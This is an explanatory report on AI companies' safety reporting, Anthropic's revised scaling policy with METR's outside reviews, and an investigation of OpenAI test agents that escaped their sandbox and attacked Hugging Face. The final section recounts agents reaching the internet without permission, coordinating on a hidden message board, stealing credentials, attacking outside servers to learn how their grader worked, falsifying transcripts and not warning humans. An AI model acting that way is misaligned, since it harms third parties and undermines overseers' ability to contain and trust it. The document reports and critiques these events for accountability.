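However, a weaker model can be easier to misuse. SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the same instructions for a financial-advice chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours on new instructions, but many businesses would reuse their old ones. The test has little bearing on biological weapons or other catastrophic risks, and SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults. Still, a system card could have warned customers about this.

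When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, the company cited its 2023 commitments and its safety framework. OpenAI seems to read the commitments' phrase "the current industry frontier" as the frontier at the time of release, which excludes GPT-4.1. The framework covers new deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that an existing safeguards report doesn't address. This is a sensible way to decide which models need the most testing, but it leaves OpenAI to judge what is plausible, and outsiders can't check that judgment without a system card.

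On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). That day OpenAI also published some scores for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 on resisting jailbreak prompts written by people and 0.23 on a harder academic set. The page covered forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions, but not how much GPT-4.1 could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes how Anthropic later tested GPT-4.1 when the two companies examined each other's models.

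### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by 29 August, TIME reported. It published a model card some time after the launch. xAI had not joined the White House commitments of July 2023, so the relevant promise is the one it made at Seoul. It had also fallen behind on its own schedule before Grok 4 came out. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentions that xAI had missed its deadline for a promised safety report that May.

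xAI may well have tested the model properly, since it reported giving an outside evaluator more than five weeks with it before launch. But early users could not read what those tests had found. Google and OpenAI at least gave a reason for publishing late or not at all, while TIME reports no explanation from xAI.

### How to keep a promise and publish nothing

In all three launches, whether the company owed a safety report depended on a few words that it defined for itself. If "release" means a production launch, a company doesn't have to publish a model card for an experiment or a preview, however many people use it. Some models never reach production. Google DeepMind notes on its *Model cards* page that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under the policy Doshi described, Google would never have had to publish a card for it.

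If the duty to publish a safety report applies only to "frontier" models, a company can release a very capable model without one as long as a better model exists. Google planned to publish its detailed technical report only once per "model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

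A company could combine these definitions by launching its best model as a preview, keeping it there for six months, and then releasing a stronger one. The old model would no longer be at the frontier, so the company could claim to have kept its word even though millions of people had used the model without a safety report. None of the three companies did this, and Google did publish its results. Counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, as the demand requires, would close the biggest loophole, but someone would still have to define "frontier" and set a deadline.

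Companies can publish a safety report on the day they release a model, as OpenAI did for o3 and GPT-5. Earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had released its research tool, deep research, 22 days before publishing its report.

### What the reports leave out

A report can come out on time and still be hard to check. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard they had helped to write for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A good report should, for instance, include a sample question, explain how the testers drew out the model's abilities, give human experts' scores and state what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

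For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. The Google report they graded was the one from 27 June, which was not particularly detailed despite the three-month wait.

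Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which made the biology results look like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model somewhat.)

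OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no improvement. But OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The developers published their advice on the format after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring it, but the report's readers still got a misleading picture.

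Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No report met any of the other seven. None contained a sample question or fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Companies may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, such as to avoid helping attackers. In that case, Reed and colleagues suggest showing the details to an independent party who can vouch for them publicly.

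The sample is small and covers one kind of test in one area of risk. The researchers chose some of the most detailed reports, so the rest of the industry probably did worse in spring 2025. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

Published safety figures can also change when the tests change. In April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the company's safety rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, after revising its tests, Google reported an improvement of 0.8 points for the same model. It warned readers not to compare the two figures directly.

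### Whether the results support the safety claims

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report test results and then declare their models safe enough, mostly without explaining how the results lead to that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests in its report. OpenAI judged it to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with a known biological threat, but did not say what score would have shown that it could. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so being weaker than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe.

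Stein-Perlman also thought the companies underestimate their models because they don't try hard enough to draw out what the models can do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google first reported about 0.15 for a model on its AI research test, then recalculated to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Real users can try again when a model fails, so the higher figure is probably closer to what the model can do for them.

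He was less critical of Google's cyber results, which he thought low enough to suggest that the model was safe, although Google had not published its thresholds.

A very high bar may make sense, despite Stein-Perlman's objection, because the tests are much easier than real work. They rarely require a model to keep track of a large project or learn over weeks, so a model could beat experts on them and still be little help to someone building a weapon. But if a high score is weak evidence of danger, the company needs other evidence that the model is safe, and should publish it. Google comes closest to doing so. It had experts judge the model's answers to open-ended questions about the steps towards a weapon, and concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" get users through the hardest steps. Outsiders can't check this, because Google published the experts' overall conclusion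 but not the answers they judged.

Stein-Perlman doubted that better tests would change much, because he did not expect companies to base their safeguards or launch decisions on the results. Another reader found this circular, since nobody had settled what counts as a good test or who gets to decide. But if a company stated in advance which results would stop a launch, others could find out whether the tests matter. Reed and colleagues recommend the milder step of publishing an indication of which results would suggest a higher risk, which the company could revise as it learned more.

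### Safety reports in 2026

OpenAI was still publishing system cards in 2026, including for models not built for hard reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, covers forbidden content, attempts to trick the model and health questions. It also covers mental health, using simulated users who pressure the model over a conversation. OpenAI's launch tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update a year earlier included nothing like this.

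Outsiders can't always tell from a company's website whether a model card came out on launch day. Google DeepMind lists its model cards by the date of the latest update, and several older models share the same date in February 2025. Finding out what users could read at launch requires an archived copy.

The timing of a safety report matters more for open-weight models, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If a late test goes badly, a company can add a filter to a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can't do either to copies people have already downloaded. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, so releasing a model without a safety report would not break any promise they made there.

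## Anthropic's rewritten safety policy and the outside reviews of its risk reports

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. For more than two years, the RSP included a promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. It also committed to publishing regular reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. METR has reviewed parts of these reports, with access to material that the public can't see.

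### What version 3.0 changed

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the earlier pledge as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did. The earlier policy also grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
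|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promised not to | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Safeguards for more capable models | A list of controls for each AI Safety Level | A plan for Anthropic, plus tougher recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone |
| Plans for future safety work | No public roadmap required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic grades itself |
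| Argument about risk | Required for misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards.

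Neither promise covers a situation that seems quite likely, in which a rival is close behind and not especially careful. Anthropic also concedes that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to know whether either promise applies. It will then have to use its judgment, and it can carry on if it isn't sure how far ahead it is.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for Anthropic's safety work, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Some goals are specific enough to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build, by January 2027, a better way to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people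 to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

The Risk Reports are a bigger step. A system card covers a model at launch, while a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and to report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from its previous description. The August 2026 report disclosed an awkward case. Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and raised its rating of chemical and biological risk, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of this without the report.

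### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If Anthropic stops work on a dangerous model and a less careful competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the public faces the same danger, while Anthropic loses customers and the frontier models it needs for safety research. In the company's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in a reply to a critic, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively at the frontier.

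The old thresholds were also getting hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A threshold constrains a company only once the company decides that it has crossed it, and a company that would then have to stop has a strong motive to decide that it hasn't. A Risk Report is due every few months whatever the tests find, and anyone can notice if it doesn't appear. Regular reports might therefore constrain Anthropic more in practice than a promise to stop that depends on a measurement nobody can make reliably.

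GovAI gave the rewrite qualified support, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't honor. It added that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

These are good arguments for a more flexible rule, but Anthropic gave up the old one early. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The measurement problem also remains, because Anthropic still has to decide whether a model is "highly capable" before its promises to delay take effect.

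### A rule that its author can rewrite

Critics think a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it as soon as keeping it might hurt the company. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that version 3.0 of the policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as holding back a powerful model for months. Those choices are real evidence of good intentions, but they don't give outsiders the assurance about future decisions that the pledge was meant to provide.

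Anthropic has changed the policy often, issuing four more versions between April and July 2026, the last of which was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some changes bind the company more tightly, but others do not clearly do so. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A year earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the version it published that day extended the deadline to six months.

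Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed, low-quality tests, which is plausible given what happened at OpenAI with GPT-4o. It also publishes its changes to the policy, so critics can at least see what it has given up. But Anthropic can make those changes with only its own board's approval, whereas the people a law restrains usually can't rewrite it by themselves.

### Who can stop a release

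Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" about any release plans that follow from it. Either could presumably block a release by withholding approval, though version 3.0 of the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The two then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that Anthropic created to help choose its directors.

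The board and the Trust must give explicit approval in one case, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors' models already pose. A check is sensible here because any company in a race will find that argument tempting. But the same two executives oversee the report, so they probably also decide how much it relies on the argument.

Otherwise the board would have to use its ordinary powers over management, up to replacing the chief executive. The Trust has less say than the board, which must consult it about changes to the RSP but doesn't need its consent. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewer. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

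Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted reports and can report suspected breaches anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. Nobody outside Anthropic can stop a release under the RSP, but the company promises to commission an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right.

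### What METR saw

Outsiders can still criticise the argument for a release if Anthropic lets them read it. METR first did this in a trial run in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might act on goals of their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but "not fully negligible". METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and received further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions during the process.

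| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts; further non-public evidence |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, including five passages cut from the public version; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions |
| 8 May 2026 | February Risk Report, section on automated research | Non-public materials, plus the evidence from the March review |
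| 20 October 2026 | August Risk Report, section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| 5 November 2026 | August Risk Report, section on automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |

This is the closest any company has come to a published outside check of its whole safety argument, but METR reviewed only the sections on two of the four dangers in the August report. It did not review the section on known chemical and biological weapons, where the eleven-month gap had been.

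METR's two reviews also came late, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its report on 14 August. Under version 3.0, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days when a full review is compulsory. In November METR was still judging the risk from models as they stood on 15 July, and Anthropic had since released newer ones. Reviews on this schedule come too late to stop a launch, though they can improve the next report.

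METR has some independence from the companies it reviews. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in six months of fundraising in 2026. But the companies give it model access and free usage, and it couldn't write these reviews without Anthropic's cooperation.

### Where METR disagreed

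METR's disagreements with Anthropic have often been about its reasoning, even where METR accepted the conclusion. METR (2026) thought that the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report was generally presented clearly but that the reasoning was weak in several places. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test, which makes a clean result less reassuring. Anthropic gave METR another version of the report on 3 March, and METR (2026) named the same main disagreement in its review of that version.

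In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR reviewed this argument twice. Its original review covered the report as METR first received it, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of planned changes. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make these changes in the public report, but advised people to read the original review. That was a good precaution, because readers may not understand a criticism if the company corrects its report before the criticism appears.

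In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review of the August section "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

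A veto makes even a frank review harder to trust, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one. It also fits badly with version 3.0, under which outside reviewers keep confidential information secret but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish". Anthropic probably didn't break its policy, because it has to arrange a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and it had not said it had such a model.

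### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

The November review was much more thorough. It was part of a wider study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which METR had about eleven weeks of internal data, surveys and roughly fifteen interviews with key staff. This makes the review closer to an AAL-2 audit, though it covered only a single question.

Anthropic now considers its threshold for AI research met when capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that the available signs pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers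 would have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July, so the disagreement is milder than it may sound.

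thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The wide range supports Anthropic's complaint that such thresholds are hard to measure, and it is also a good reason to let outsiders examine the data.

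Most people can't check METR's estimate either. METR submitted a study of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

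McCandlish's second reason is serious because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would worsen the problem that METR was studying. But it also covers the information that competitors would pay for, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic cut for safety and how much for profit. The public has to take the word of METR, which is now the kind of independent party that Reed and colleagues proposed.

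### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has revised reports in response to METR, as it did with the pilot. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic also found a set that its own search had missed, which led it to a fourth case of a model getting into an outside system during a test, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The biggest change came in November, in the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale. Zinner compared three versions of these documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, it disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

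METR may have influenced this determination, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic had its own data and had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to be exact that doesn't apply to a voluntary report.

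A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9. Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is going. The policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. This is reasonable if the aim is to act in time, but Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

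Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and outside review of its Risk Reports. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development unless specified safeguards were in place. Under version 3.0, it would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all its competitors were being more careful. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

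## The Hugging Face break-in and the outside investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a long task by itself. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so outside checks at launch would not have covered it.

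The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a security flaw in software. OpenAI uses the test to learn how much damage a model could do, so it turns off the filters that normally block such requests. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, to contain them.

### The attack and the weeks before it

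Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal service that supplies software packages | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
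| 4–5 July | Their activity crashed the service | Security staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
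| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A security tool raised an alert and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. Over the following weekend, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

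Hugging Face caught the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no tampering with its public models but did not know whose model was behind the attack. The attackers worked without safety filters, but when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, those models' filters blocked the material. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines.

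OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after this announcement, but only as a customer worried about its data. It linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### Who was watching the agents

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The first came in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

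The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through OpenAI's network, much the same behaviour that led to the attack two weeks later. The on-call staff nevertheless advised against stopping the run. They may have thought this activity was normal for a hacking test, and it can be hard to tell whether an agent is attacking its assigned target or the systems around it.

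By 5 July, security staff had found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the flaw and told the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. Fixing the one flaw, a reasonable response in an ordinary case, was not enough here because OpenAI had restarted agents that were looking for flaws.

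OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. Before the attack, OpenAI used it mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack, and a problem is easier to catch once you know about it.

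The company's training had made such behaviour more likely. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools failed. Some received a reward for solving the task this way, which reinforced the probing.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents inside its own systems, not Hugging Face's. The agents read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the break-in on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That gives the company too much credit, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems six days before OpenAI's alert.

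OpenAI now admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, but only OpenAI can see whether its staff follow the rule.

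### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods at length. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

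The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the earlier incidents in training. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI and advisers it hired, such as the security company CrowdStrike. This is a large gap, because the decisions of 27 June and 7 July matter more for holding OpenAI to account than the agents' reasoning does.

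The investigators eventually had unusually good evidence on the questions they did cover. By the end of their first visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing from these, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agent that wrote them.

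OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. With the larger set, they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent.

This episode is the best evidence that the investigation was a real check. The investigators suspected that their records were incomplete, found a way to measure how much was missing and got most of it. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but it could have refused, and the investigators would then have had to publish conclusions based on less than half of the evidence.

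The outside investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

### AI agents as investigators

The three investigators could not read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

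These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository, but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out.

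Mother Jones quoted Greenblatt as later writing that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The investigators would presumably agree that it was incomplete, since their title includes the word "brief" and they say that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time without AI.

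Some of the investigation's results depend on the AI analysis more than others. The investigators report that about 1,200 agents used the message board, which is close to the number of transcripts that a plain text search found. They also report that about 700 agents joined the attack, but this figure depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol counted as taking part. It is probably the right order of magnitude, but the exact number could easily be wrong.

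### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the message board let them share discoveries and divide up the work. One agent assigned tasks to many of the others. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. They rarely gave up. The longer the agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to start looking for a way around it.

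According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said more specifically in its first statement that the models were trying to get the test's solutions.

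Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

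If the agents had wanted only the answers to the test, OpenAI could have done much to prevent another attack by hiding the answers better. But that would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool whoever marks the test.

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these entries appeared to be small experiments. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. The investigators found no agents that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

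### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions.

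The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admitted that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Air-crash investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to the evidence and don't depend on an airline to invite them back.

According to The Decoder, METR had said that a fuller investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Six days on site is too short even for an AAL-1 audit under the standards that Brundage and colleagues propose. But the investigators went deeper in one narrow area, because they saw the raw reasoning of a thousand agents, which an AAL-1 auditor might never see.

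### How long disclosure took

How soon a victim learns of a break-in depends on how long the company takes to notice it and how long it then takes to tell someone. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it to its own agents. It told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

OpenAI was slower to notify the Australian government than it had been to call Hugging Face. In June, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September, so it took one to three months to notice and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. It may have needed time to confirm what had happened, but on 28 July it had promised to "continue to notify service owners directly" as it found more cases.

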